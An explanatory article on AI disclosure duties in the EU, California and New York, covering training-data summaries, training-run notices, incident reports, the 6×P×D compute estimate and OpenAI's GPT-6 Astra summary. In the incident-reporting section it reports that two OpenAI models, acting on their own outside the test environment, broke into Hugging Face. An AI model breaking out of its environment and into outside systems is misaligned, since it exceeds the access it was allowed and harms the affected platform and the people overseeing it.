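# What AI providers must disclose about training data, large training runs and incidents, and what the disclosures show

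## The three duties and what they are for

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require companies that build large AI models to disclose some information about them. The disclosures take three forms. A training-data summary is a public description of the material a model learned from. Companies send a regulator a training-run notice when the computation used to train a model has passed, or will pass, a threshold set by law, and an incident report when something has gone seriously wrong. The company or body that develops a model and puts it on the market is its "provider" in EU law and its "developer" in the American statutes.

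Only the EU has all three duties. California requires data summaries and incident reports, under two separate statutes, and New York will require incident reports from 1 January 2027. Neither state requires a training-run notice, although a presidential order imposed one across the United States from 2023 until January 2025.

### One example of each

OpenAI placed its model GPT-6 Astra on the EU market on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before, is a seven-page form on which the company ticked boxes and wrote short descriptions. It ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" (words or pieces of words) for text and "more than 1 billion" for images. It named one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and one crawler, its own GPTBot. It confirmed that it may train on what people type into products such as ChatGPT, subject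 to their privacy settings. In the space for the most relevant web domains, OpenAI listed kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, but did not name any domains.

Training-run notices go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and are not public, so the following example is invented. Suppose a provider plans a model with 240 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and 16 trillion tokens of training text. Its engineers can calculate beforehand that the run will take about 2.3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. This exceeds the legal threshold of 10^25, so the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider gives the total to two significant figures (the Commission's own example is 2.3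 × 10^25) and describes how it made the estimate.

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own and outside the test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, then complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Incident reporting is supposed to prevent regulators from finding out this way. Whether this break-in met any statute's definition of a serious incident is a separate legal question, but a report on such an event need not be long. The reporting form prescribed in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) has four entries: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and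 whether the developer's internal use of the model was involved.

### Models, tokens and training compute

The EU duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which the AI Act defines by their "significant generality" and ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Generality is hard to measure directly, so the European Commission uses a rule of thumb. It expects a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The model's actual abilities take precedence over this rule. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or model the weather. The category also includes models trained with less compute than the threshold if they can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

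Training such a model usually begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce its errors. Post-training comes afterwards and includes training on smaller sets of worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted using rewards for good results. The Commission treats the large pretraining run and anything the same provider later does to the model as one model's lifecycle, so one disclosure can cover many releases. For example, OpenAI's form applies to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

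Training compute is the total number of operations that all this takes. For many language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. The system uses two of these to make a prediction, because it multiplies and adds once per parameter. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes roughly twice as many operations and so adds four.

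Under the formula, compute depends on both the size of a model and the length of its training, so a small model trained for long enough can require more compute than a larger one. In the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold for general-purpose models. Another model has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. It took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

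A token counts toward D each time the model trains on it. In another of the Commission's examples, a provider had 61 billion tokens of text and went through them 164 times, so D was about 10 trillion. D therefore can't be calculated from the size of the dataset alone.

The formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses every parameter on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so for them P must count only the parameters in use. Reinforcement learning also adds computation that 6 × P × D leaves out, because the model must generate attempts before they can be rewarded.

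The Act defines a smaller class of general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to this class. That threshold is a hundred times the one for general-purpose models. In the EU, providers must submit training-run notices and incident reports only for models with systemic risk, but they must provide a data summary for every general-purpose model on the market.

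### What each duty is meant to achieve

According to *Recital 107* in the AI Act's preamble, available at ai-act-law.eu, the data summary should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" to exercise and enforce their rights under EU law. For example, a newspaper that wants to negotiate a licence or sue needs some idea of whether a provider used its articles. The recital suggests that providers list their main data collections and describe the remaining sources in prose. To protect trade secrets, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

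Those two aims are in tension. Rightsholders nearly always ask about particular works, and a general overview can at best indicate that a provider is more or less likely to have used them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise presents the summary as a way to help rightsholders obtain relevant information. "Legitimate interests" covers more than copyright, and someone worried about personal data could plausibly rely on the phrase too. But the recital does not mention dangerous abilities, so anyone who reads a summary for signs of danger is using it for a purpose the drafters did not intend.

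The training-run notice is meant only for the regulator, and it is useful because it comes early. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112*, large training runs require so much planning and reserved computing capacity that providers can know before a run ends whether it will cross the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office anticipate powerful models and lets providers start talking to it before release. The recital treats this as especially important for models planned for open-source release, because protective measures are harder to apply afterwards. Providers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A provider can also use the notice to argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it.

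Incident reports serve two purposes, response and learning, and New York's statute separates them fairly clearly. It sets short deadlines to help authorities respond. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state office in charge. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The state office can then pass reports to other parts of government.

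To support learning from incidents, the New York State Senate's text provides for a yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders from 2028. The report will contain anonymised, aggregated information about incidents and any changes to the law that the office recommends. Developers' individual reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. This confidentiality may well make developers more candid, but it slows learning. If a developer reports a flaw in January 2027, it need not appear in the yearly report until 2028, and then without the developer's name, while competitors may be building models with the same flaw.

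### What a disclosure states and what follows from it

Each of these documents raises two questions that people easily confuse: what the provider has stated, and what a reader can infer from it about the model's abilities and dangers. A reader can answer the first from the text, leaving aside whether the statement is true. The second depends on outside evidence about how data, compute and incidents relate to what models do.

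The providers of two dense models can both accurately tick "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text even if only one model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. By the formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on a single pass over 12 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Training the invented model from before, with 240 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, takes 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above it. A reader cannot tell from the box alone which model the Act presumes to be among the most advanced in the world, because the form has no field for parameters and its top size band has no upper limit.

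The AI Office can calculate an upper limit on a model's size by combining the compute figure in the notice with the token count in the summary. For example, a dense model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens using 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP can have at most about 380 billion parameters. The public cannot make this calculation because it has only the summary.

Even the exact compute figure would not answer most of the second question. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and defends it mainly because providers can estimate it easily. Incident reports have a similar weakness. If one provider files ten and another files two, the first may have a more dangerous model, more users, or a better system for noticing failures, and a regulator cannot tell which from the count.

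### From the 2023 order to December 2026

The United States government was the first to require notice of large training runs. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make companies report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Congress had passed no statute that would have kept the reporting requirement in force.

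The EU put its duties into legislation, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its notification threshold is ten times lower than the American one. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission expected providers that were training a model with systemic risk on that day, for release in the EU, to notify it within two weeks. Models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties or fine providers until 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August that year.

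Between those stages the EU amended the Act. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the technical standards and national authorities that other parts of the Act depend on were running late, and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay behind headlines about a "delayed AI Act" applies to high-risk AI systems, a separate category with its own rules. None of the eleven changes listed on the page *Digital Omnibus on AI* at euaiact.com, an independent legal site, removes or postpones a duty to publish a data summary, notify a training run or report an incident. The law firm Wilson Sonsini likewise finds that the start of enforcement on 2 August was unaffected.

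The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review", and the Commission can change it without revising the whole Act.

California has two very different disclosure statutes. AB 2013, signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. It took effect on 1 January 2026, covers systems released since the start of 2022, and has been challenged on constitutional grounds. SB 53, signed a year later and in force from the same day, deals with catastrophic risk. It requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). SB 53 also has a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which is used to define which developers the law covers but does not require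 anyone to send a notice when they cross it.

New York's RAISE Act took longer to settle. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with a memorandum objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity". The legislature agreed to amend it, and Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as aligning the act with SB 53 and notes that they make the state's Department of Financial Services responsible for rulemaking and enforcement. The two laws still differ on incident reporting, for which New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. A company that operates in both states will in practice have to meet the shorter deadline.

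On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot strike down a state statute, which takes a court or an act of Congress. If a federal reporting rule at least as strict as New York's is adopted, the state office may accept compliance with that rule instead, provided the developer sends New York a copy of each report.

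The table sets out the duties as they stand in December 2026.

| Law and duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d): training-data summary | Placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market | The public | By the date of release; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 52(1): training-run notice | Training compute has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, through the AI Office | Without delay, and within two weeks at most | No, though the Act provides for a public list of models with systemic risk |
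| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c): incident report | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No |
| California AB 2013: training-data summary | Offering Californians a generative AI system released since 1 January 2022 | The public, on the developer's website | Before the system becomes available; 1 January 2026 for earlier systems | Yes |
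| California SB 53: incident report | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Cal OES | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, only a yearly anonymised report from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027): incident report | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, only a yearly anonymised report from 2028 |

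## What a training-data summary must contain

Providers in the EU must write their summaries using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which also includes 34 paragraphs on how to fill it in. This applies to providers of free and open-source models too. The summary covers data from every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, whether or not anyone holds rights in the data. It leaves out documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

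### Identity, kinds of data and size

The form opens with the provider's name and contact details, its EU representative if the provider is based outside the EU, the exact versions of the model, and the date each version went on the EU market. A provider that made its model by modifying another general-purpose model must name the original and link to its summary if there is one. Outsiders can use these answers to find out where to send a complaint and to trace a modified model back to the original.

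Next, the provider ticks the kinds of data it used (the template calls them "modalities") and a size band for each.

| Kind of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
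| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The sizes refer to the data that remain after filtering, just before training. The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000, which makes it nearly as vague as the open-ended top band. Even exact counts would be hard to compare, because they depend on how a provider's software splits text into tokens. Open Future, a European think tank, made this point in *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), while the AI Office was still drafting the template. It wanted providers to describe or link to that software. The final template makes this optional and provides a comment box for it.

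The remaining general fields cover the types of content (such as fiction, press articles and source code), the month in which the provider last collected data, the languages in the data, and regional or demographic characteristics if the provider has that information readily available. A company planning a Maltese customer-service bot could check whether the training data included any Maltese, though not how much. A newspaper would learn that the provider used press articles, but not which publishers they came from.

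### Datasets that other people compiled

The provider must name and link to each "large" dataset that a third party compiled and that anyone can download for free. A dataset is large if, for any kind of data in it, its size exceeds 3% of the total size of all publicly available datasets of that kind used for training. The provider measures the size after filtering and may not split a dataset to get below the threshold. Smaller datasets need only a general description.

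This field is probably the most useful on the form for someone looking for a particular work, because they can download the dataset and search it. A match makes it likely that the model was trained on the work but doesn't prove it, because the provider may have used only part of the dataset, in which case it has to describe only its general approach to selecting that part.

The 3% threshold lets providers leave a lot of data unnamed. At most 33 datasets can each exceed 3% of a total, so the list for any one kind of data is short. If a provider took 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, it need not name one with 300 billion tokens, about three million books at 100,000 tokens each. *EU transparency obligations for AI providers have come into force*, by the Danish rightsholders' group Rettighedsalliancen, applies the rule to Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta used to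 train its first Llama model. Books3 had at most 85 gigabytes of text, less than 1.7% of the model's text data, so Meta would not have to name it if it released that model in Europe today. The group expects the same problem with most popular models, because nearly all of them use Common Crawl, which is so big that other datasets fall below 3%.

The form requires much less detail about private data. A provider that has bought licences from rightsholders or their representatives ticks "yes" and marks the kinds of data, but doesn't have to disclose the other party, the works or the amounts. The Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about their own contracts. This reasoning is fair for a publisher that signed one, but less so for a photographer whose agency licensed its whole archive, since the category includes deals with collecting societies and content aggregators.

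A provider must list the main private datasets it obtained in other ways, such as from a data broker, only if their use is publicly known. It describes the rest by kind of data, nature of content and language. The level of detail therefore depends on how the provider acquired the data, not on what the data contain. A provider could name a collection of books if it downloaded them for free, but describe the same collection only as "literary text" if it got them from a broker.

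### Crawled websites and the top 10%

A provider that crawled the web, or had someone else do it, must name its crawlers and describe their purposes, the months in which they ran, and the kinds of site they visited. It must also describe how the crawlers behaved, for example when they encountered a paywall or a robots.txt file, which a site's owner uses to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. Website owners can check these answers against their server logs. If a named crawler fetched pages that the owner's robots.txt file had disallowed, the owner has evidence for a complaint.

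The provider must then list the "most relevant" internet domains, which are the top 10% of all domains by amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

Pages that came through Common Crawl don't count towards this list, because Common Crawl is a public dataset and belongs in the earlier field. A news site could therefore be among a model's biggest sources of text and still be missing from the list. If a rightsholder asks about a domain that isn't listed, the Commission recommends but doesn't require that the provider say whether it scraped the site and used it for training.

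The template also leaves unclear how a provider should count the top 10%. It says to do so "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable", which could mean a separate top 10% for text, images and video, or one ranking of everything together. It does not specify whether to measure size in bytes, tokens or something else.

Suppose a provider crawls 20 sites, ten with only text and ten with only images. The table shows the two largest of each kind.

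| Invented site | Content | Gigabytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| dailynews | Text | 40 | 10 billion |
| bigforum | Text | 20 | 5 billion |
| photoshare | Images | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| stockpics | Images | 500 | 0.5 billion |

If the provider ranks text and image sites separately, it lists the top site of the ten in each group, dailynews and photoshare. If it pools all 20 sites and ranks them by gigabytes, it lists photoshare and stockpics and omits the newspaper. If it ranks the pooled sites by tokens, it lists dailynews and bigforum, so photographers can't tell from the list which image sites were used.

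Most sites have both text and pictures, which gives providers another reason to prefer pooling. If all 20 sites had both, a pooled list would still contain two names, while separate rankings could contain four.

The European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), a set of slides from 17 January, proposed a clearer rule that the final version dropped: the top 10% of domains "per type of data modality". *How to train your GPAI model*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, described the draft in the same terms. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported two weeks after the final version came out that the Commission was preparing further guidance on the point. The European Commission's FAQ repeats the 10% figure without explaining how to count it. The AI Office would have some basis for rejecting the second list above, because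 a list with no text sites would be hard to call "representative", but it would have a harder time showing which list the provider should have published.

### User data, synthetic data and everything else

The form has two yes-or-no questions about user data. The first is whether the provider trained the model on people's interactions with AI models, such as their prompts. The second is whether it used data from its other products, such as email or social media. If so, the provider describes those products in general terms. People who use them then know to check their privacy settings or ask the company about their own data. The provider doesn't have to state how much user data went into the model, and the form excludes data that a business customer supplied to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

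Synthetic data here means the output of one AI model used to train another. The provider must name any general-purpose model on the market that it used in this way. If it used a model that isn't on the market, even one of its own, it must give information about that model, including a general description of its training data if this is known and rightsholders may need it. Without that rule, a provider could train an unreleased model on books it doesn't want to disclose, train the released model on the first one's output, and report only "synthetic data". The disclosure also lets a company see whether a competitor trained a model on its model's output, a practice known as distillation.

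The last field covers data that fits nowhere else, such as scanned paper documents and examples that the provider paid people to write or label. The provider need only describe this data in a short narrative.

### Opt-outs and illegal content

EU copyright law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder hasn't opted out. The template therefore has a field where providers describe the steps they took to respect opt-outs and the technical signals they honour. Providers must also state whether they have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which includes commitments on opt-outs. Publishers can check whether a provider recognises the signal on their website. If it doesn't, they can add one that it does recognise, although this won't help with pages the provider has already copied.

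The other field on processing covers measures to keep out content that is illegal under EU law. The Commission mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works, and suggests measures such as blocklists, keywords and automatic classifiers. Providers need only describe their measures in general terms. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) objects that a company could technically comply by writing that it used "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms". An outsider could learn from such an answer that some filter exists, but not what it removes or misses.

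### Updates, modified models and older models

The summary must be online when the model goes on the market, both on the provider's website and wherever else the provider distributes the model. If the provider later trains the model on new data that change the summary's content, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. One summary can cover several models or versions if its content would be the same for each.

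A company that modifies another provider's model enough to become a provider itself must name the original model but report only the data it used for the modification. When a provider releases a new version of its own model, the new summary covers only the added data and links to the earlier summary, so a reader may have to follow several links to learn what a model was trained on.

Some of those links will have no summary to point to for now, because models released before the duty began don't need one until August 2027. Even then, the provider may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to find. It must state and explain any such gaps. Open Future worries that providers will present new releases as updates of old models, calling them "4.5" or "3.1", to stay in the grace period longer.

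### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013, now in *Civil Code section 3111*, requires "a high-level summary of the datasets" and lists twelve things the summary must include, but it does not provide a standard form. The table lists these items beside the nearest EU fields.

| AB 2013 item | Nearest field in the EU template |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and top crawled domains; descriptions of most other sources |
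| 2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | None, apart from the purposes of crawlers |
| 3. Number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers | Size bands for each kind of data |
| 4. Types of label, or general characteristics of unlabelled data | Types of content |
| 5. Whether any data are under copyright, trademark or patent, or all are in the public domain | No direct question |
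| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Yes or no on commercial licences; some detail on other private data |
| 7. Whether the datasets include personal information | No direct question; a field on user data |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers, without identities) | None |
| 9. Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | Only opt-outs and illegal content |
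| 10. When the data were collected, and whether collection continues | Crawling period; month of latest collection |
| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes or no, plus the models that generated it |

California's list doesn't cover crawler names, opt-outs or the removal of illegal content, and developers need not name the models that produced their synthetic data. Item 1 could require more than the EU's rules, since it mentions "sources or owners" without a 3% threshold. Whether it does depends on how general a "high-level summary" may be, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the statute doesn't specify this. Item 5 reveals very little, because any developer that trains on a broad sample of the web will have to report that some of the data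 are under copyright.

The items on purpose and cleaning reflect the law's different aim. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the bill's author wanted consumers to be able to decide whether they trust an AI system and to compare it with competing ones. The June 2024 version that the committee analysed required sample values from the data, a description of any cleaning, and the dates on which the developer first and last used each dataset. The final law dropped the samples and the dates of last use, and it replaced the description of cleaning with a statement of whether the developer cleaned the data and for what purpose. It also narrowed the scope from AI in general to generative AI.

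The summary requirement applies to AI systems and services as well as their underlying models, and to substantial modifications. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or operating aircraft in the national airspace, and national security or defence systems that only federal bodies can use.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj expects any enforcement to come through California's Unfair Competition Law, probably at the attorney general's discretion. In January 2026, Sokhansanj found that the attorney general had not issued guidance or begun enforcement. Developers therefore had no template or ruling to help them decide how much to write, and xAI was already challenging the law in court.

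### What neither law requires

Neither law makes providers disclose the mixture, the share of training data that came from each source. The Commission's notice expressly rules this out. The sizes on the form are totals across all sources, so two providers could give identical answers even if source code made up 2% of one model's text and 40% of the other's. The January draft would have revealed part of the mixture because it had separate sizes for public datasets, licensed data, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data.

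The template doesn't require providers to disclose how they filter out hazardous material either. A provider might remove papers on making pathogens more infectious so that its model can provide less information about biological weapons. Such papers are generally lawful to publish, so removing them isn't a measure against illegal content, and the template excludes "data selection practices" from the field on those measures. The draft was broader and would have required providers to describe any content they considered "unwanted" and how they removed it. AB 2013's item on cleaning comes closest to requiring this disclosure, but a developer could probably satisfy it by writing that it filtered the data for quality and safety.

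Only two fields in the template relate to reinforcement learning, those for AI feedback and human-generated examples. Neither requires the provider to describe the tasks on which it rewarded the model. A provider could train a model for months on finding software flaws or running long projects without help, and no field would require it to disclose that.

A provider also doesn't have to disclose whether its training data overlap with the tests on which it reports scores. If a model was trained on the questions and answers, a high score may come from memorization. AB 2013 defines training to include testing and validation, so a developer's summary should cover its test data in general terms, but the developer doesn't have to compare the test data with the training data.

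### The dispute over how much detail is enough

Open Future regards the template as a "watered down" version of its own proposal and blames industry lobbying. Its blueprint, published with the Mozilla Foundation, would have required providers to disclose the size of each dataset and detail how the data was filtered, anonymised and labelled. Open Future (2024) also wanted the purpose of each dataset in training and a weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each kind of data. The EU's list has no weights, so a reader can't tell a site that supplied a tenth of the text from one that barely made the list.

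The changes between the January draft and the final text support much of this account, but not all of it. The Commission dropped the requirement to give sizes for each source, made the domain rule less precise and narrowed "unwanted" content to illegal content. It also let small firms with systemic-risk models use the shorter domain list, which the draft did not allow. But it lowered the threshold for naming public datasets from 5% to 3%. It also banned splitting datasets, after Open Future warned that a provider could divide Common Crawl by language or country to stay below the threshold.

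In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned the template into 242 checks and tried to score published summaries with them. This was difficult because providers answered the same free-text questions in very different ways. The researchers also couldn't find out why the Commission had included some fields and not others, because it had settled the final design in private. They had to search for the summaries, which aren't collected in one place. Their six recommendations include more structured fields, a guide to what each answer should contain, and a central portal for all summaries. Gahntz, who works at Mozilla, also contributed to Open Future's feedback on the draft, so the two sets of criticism aren't fully independent.

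The Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline" and gives several reasons for keeping it small. The Act and its preamble call only for a summary without technical detail, and the Commission considers that a list of individual works would go beyond that. The template also has to spare small firms unnecessary work and protect trade secrets, which the AI Office's slides describe as disclosing "the ingredients but not the secret recipe". Providers may disclose more than the template requires. The AI Office will not check whether a model used particular works.

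The legal argument seems strong against the work-by-work disclosure that many rightsholders wanted. It is weaker as a defence of the size bands, since a summary with narrower bands would still be a summary, and it doesn't explain the domain rule. Providers must already publish a list of domains, and telling them how to rank it would reveal nothing about how they train their models. The Commission has said it will review the template where necessary in light of experience, so it could fix the rule without a change to the Act.

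## What the published summaries disclose

OpenAI filled in almost the whole form for GPT-6 Astra, but an outsider can check very few of its answers. The table shows what OpenAI wrote on each main question and how much a reader can learn from it.

| Question | OpenAI's answer | What a reader learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Top band for text, images, audio and video | The minimum for each kind | How far above the minimum; the share from each source |
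| Latest collection | "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026" | Collection ran until four weeks before release | What OpenAI collected that late |
| Public datasets | Text from Common Crawl; the others only described | One source is open to anyone to search | Which editions of Common Crawl, how much of them, and the names of the other datasets |
| Commercial licences | Neither yes nor no, but "Other" | Some partners may give access to private archives | Who they are, and whether OpenAI pays for training rights |
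| Other private datasets | Yes, for all four kinds of data | OpenAI obtained data privately | The suppliers and the subject matter |
| Crawling | GPTBot; categories of website | Which crawler to block | The name of any website crawled |
| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Where to find the privacy settings | How much user data went in |
| Synthetic data | Made with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models | Earlier OpenAI models produced some of the data | How much; which outside companies' models also did |
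| Other sources | Data created by vendors and experienced professionals | OpenAI obtained custom-made examples of office work | Which professions and tasks |
| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" keyword rules and classifiers | The kinds of filter OpenAI has in mind | Which filters it used, and what they caught |

The size bands may overstate how much sound and footage a model was trained on. OpenAI says its audio and video are "represented in part through transcripts", so some of the hours counted may have reached the model only as text.

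In its answer on public datasets, OpenAI ticked images, audio and video as well as text, but the only dataset it names is Common Crawl, which it lists for text. If OpenAI applied the 3% rule for naming public datasets, it must have used at least 34 public datasets for each of images, audio and video, because 33 datasets of 3% or less can't add up to 100%. That is possible, but OpenAI's description is general ("image-text datasets" and the like), so a reader can't tell whether it used many small datasets or left out one it should have named.

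OpenAI gives the crawling period as "Approximately March 2013 – May 2026", but it was founded in December 2015. The first date might refer to the age of the pages, or to archives that someone else collected. OpenAI doesn't explain it, so website owners can't use the dates to work out which server logs to check.

Instead of listing the top domains, OpenAI gave categories such as document-sharing services, community sites and "region-specific portals". The words "news", "book" and "music" do not appear on the form, though "general web content" and "other text" could include any such material. Newspapers, novelists and record labels therefore cannot tell from the form whether OpenAI used their work.

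OpenAI says its licensing partnerships may cover displaying a partner's content to users, access to non-public material such as archives, or both. It also says it doesn't pursue partnerships "solely for access to publicly available data". This suggests that a publisher whose articles are free to read online may have little bargaining power if it offers only access to them.

The form has two questions on user data. OpenAI ticked "no" for interactions with "the AI model" and "yes" for interactions with its other products. The "no" is presumably accurate because nobody outside OpenAI was using GPT-6 Astra before its release, but a reader who saw only that answer would wrongly think OpenAI had used no user data. The form also covers later releases, so OpenAI would have to change the "no" to "yes" if it trained one of them on conversations with GPT-6 Astra.

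OpenAI gives the most concrete answer about copyright. It used a United States government list of notorious piracy markets "as a signal" when excluding websites. The list is public, but OpenAI doesn't commit to excluding every site on it. Filtering by website could also miss a pirated book uploaded to an ordinary document-sharing service.

### How researchers score a summary

The study by Blankvoort and colleagues scored the first few published summaries and found that vague answers are avoidable. Each of its 242 checks covers a small point, so a provider's name and contact details count separately. Of these checks, 54 concern general information, 46 concern crawled data and only 14 concern user data. Another 30 are about the document itself, such as whether it is easy to find and follows the template.

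Each question belongs to one of six dimensions, which the researchers chose after reviewing earlier work on the quality of software documentation and data. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a summary's transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up its usefulness score, which measures whether somebody could act on the information. An evaluator scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, then multiplies the score by a weight for the question's importance. Questions that don't apply aren't counted. The results are converted to percentages and then to letter grades from A+ to F.

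In January 2026 the researchers found four summaries to score. They added a fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, which resembled the template but didn't have the template's title.

| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% | Irrelevant material in some fields |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash, Poland) | 88.0% | 71.1% | Sends readers to outside papers for its public data sources |
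| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% | No contact details for the company; no version information |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% | Synthetic data reported in the wrong field; hard to save a copy |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% | Missing sections and irrelevant answers |

The Apertus summary is a PDF that covers four related models. The Swiss AI Initiative filled in every field or marked it as not applicable, and earned full marks on all six dimensions for its account of public datasets. Microsoft's document scored 3.7% for transparency on the same topic. Microsoft did not answer the question about its use of public data, writing instead that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

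The template was also easier for Apertus to fill in than for OpenAI. Most dimensions on Apertus's scorecard are marked as not applicable for private, crawled and user data, which suggests that the Swiss team answered "no" to those questions, and a "no" gets full marks. Bria AI benefited similarly because it trained only on licensed data, about which the template asks little. Of the five, only Bielik's and Phi-4's documents lost marks on crawled data, where Bielik's scored 51% for usefulness. A provider that crawls the web, buys archives and trains on its customers' conversations has many more chances to lose marks.

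*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small teams can produce good summaries, well-funded laboratories certainly can. The small teams had less to report, which weakens the argument where effort is concerned. But it holds for the fields that OpenAI left vaguest, because a company able to crawl the web for years can count how much text it took from each domain.

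The scoring also has weaknesses. One researcher scored each document and another then reviewed the scores with him, and they recorded no disagreements. Two people scoring separately would have given some idea of how much the result depends on the scorer. The researchers also chose the weights by their own judgement, and they acknowledge they haven't yet tested the framework with rightsholders, providers or regulators.

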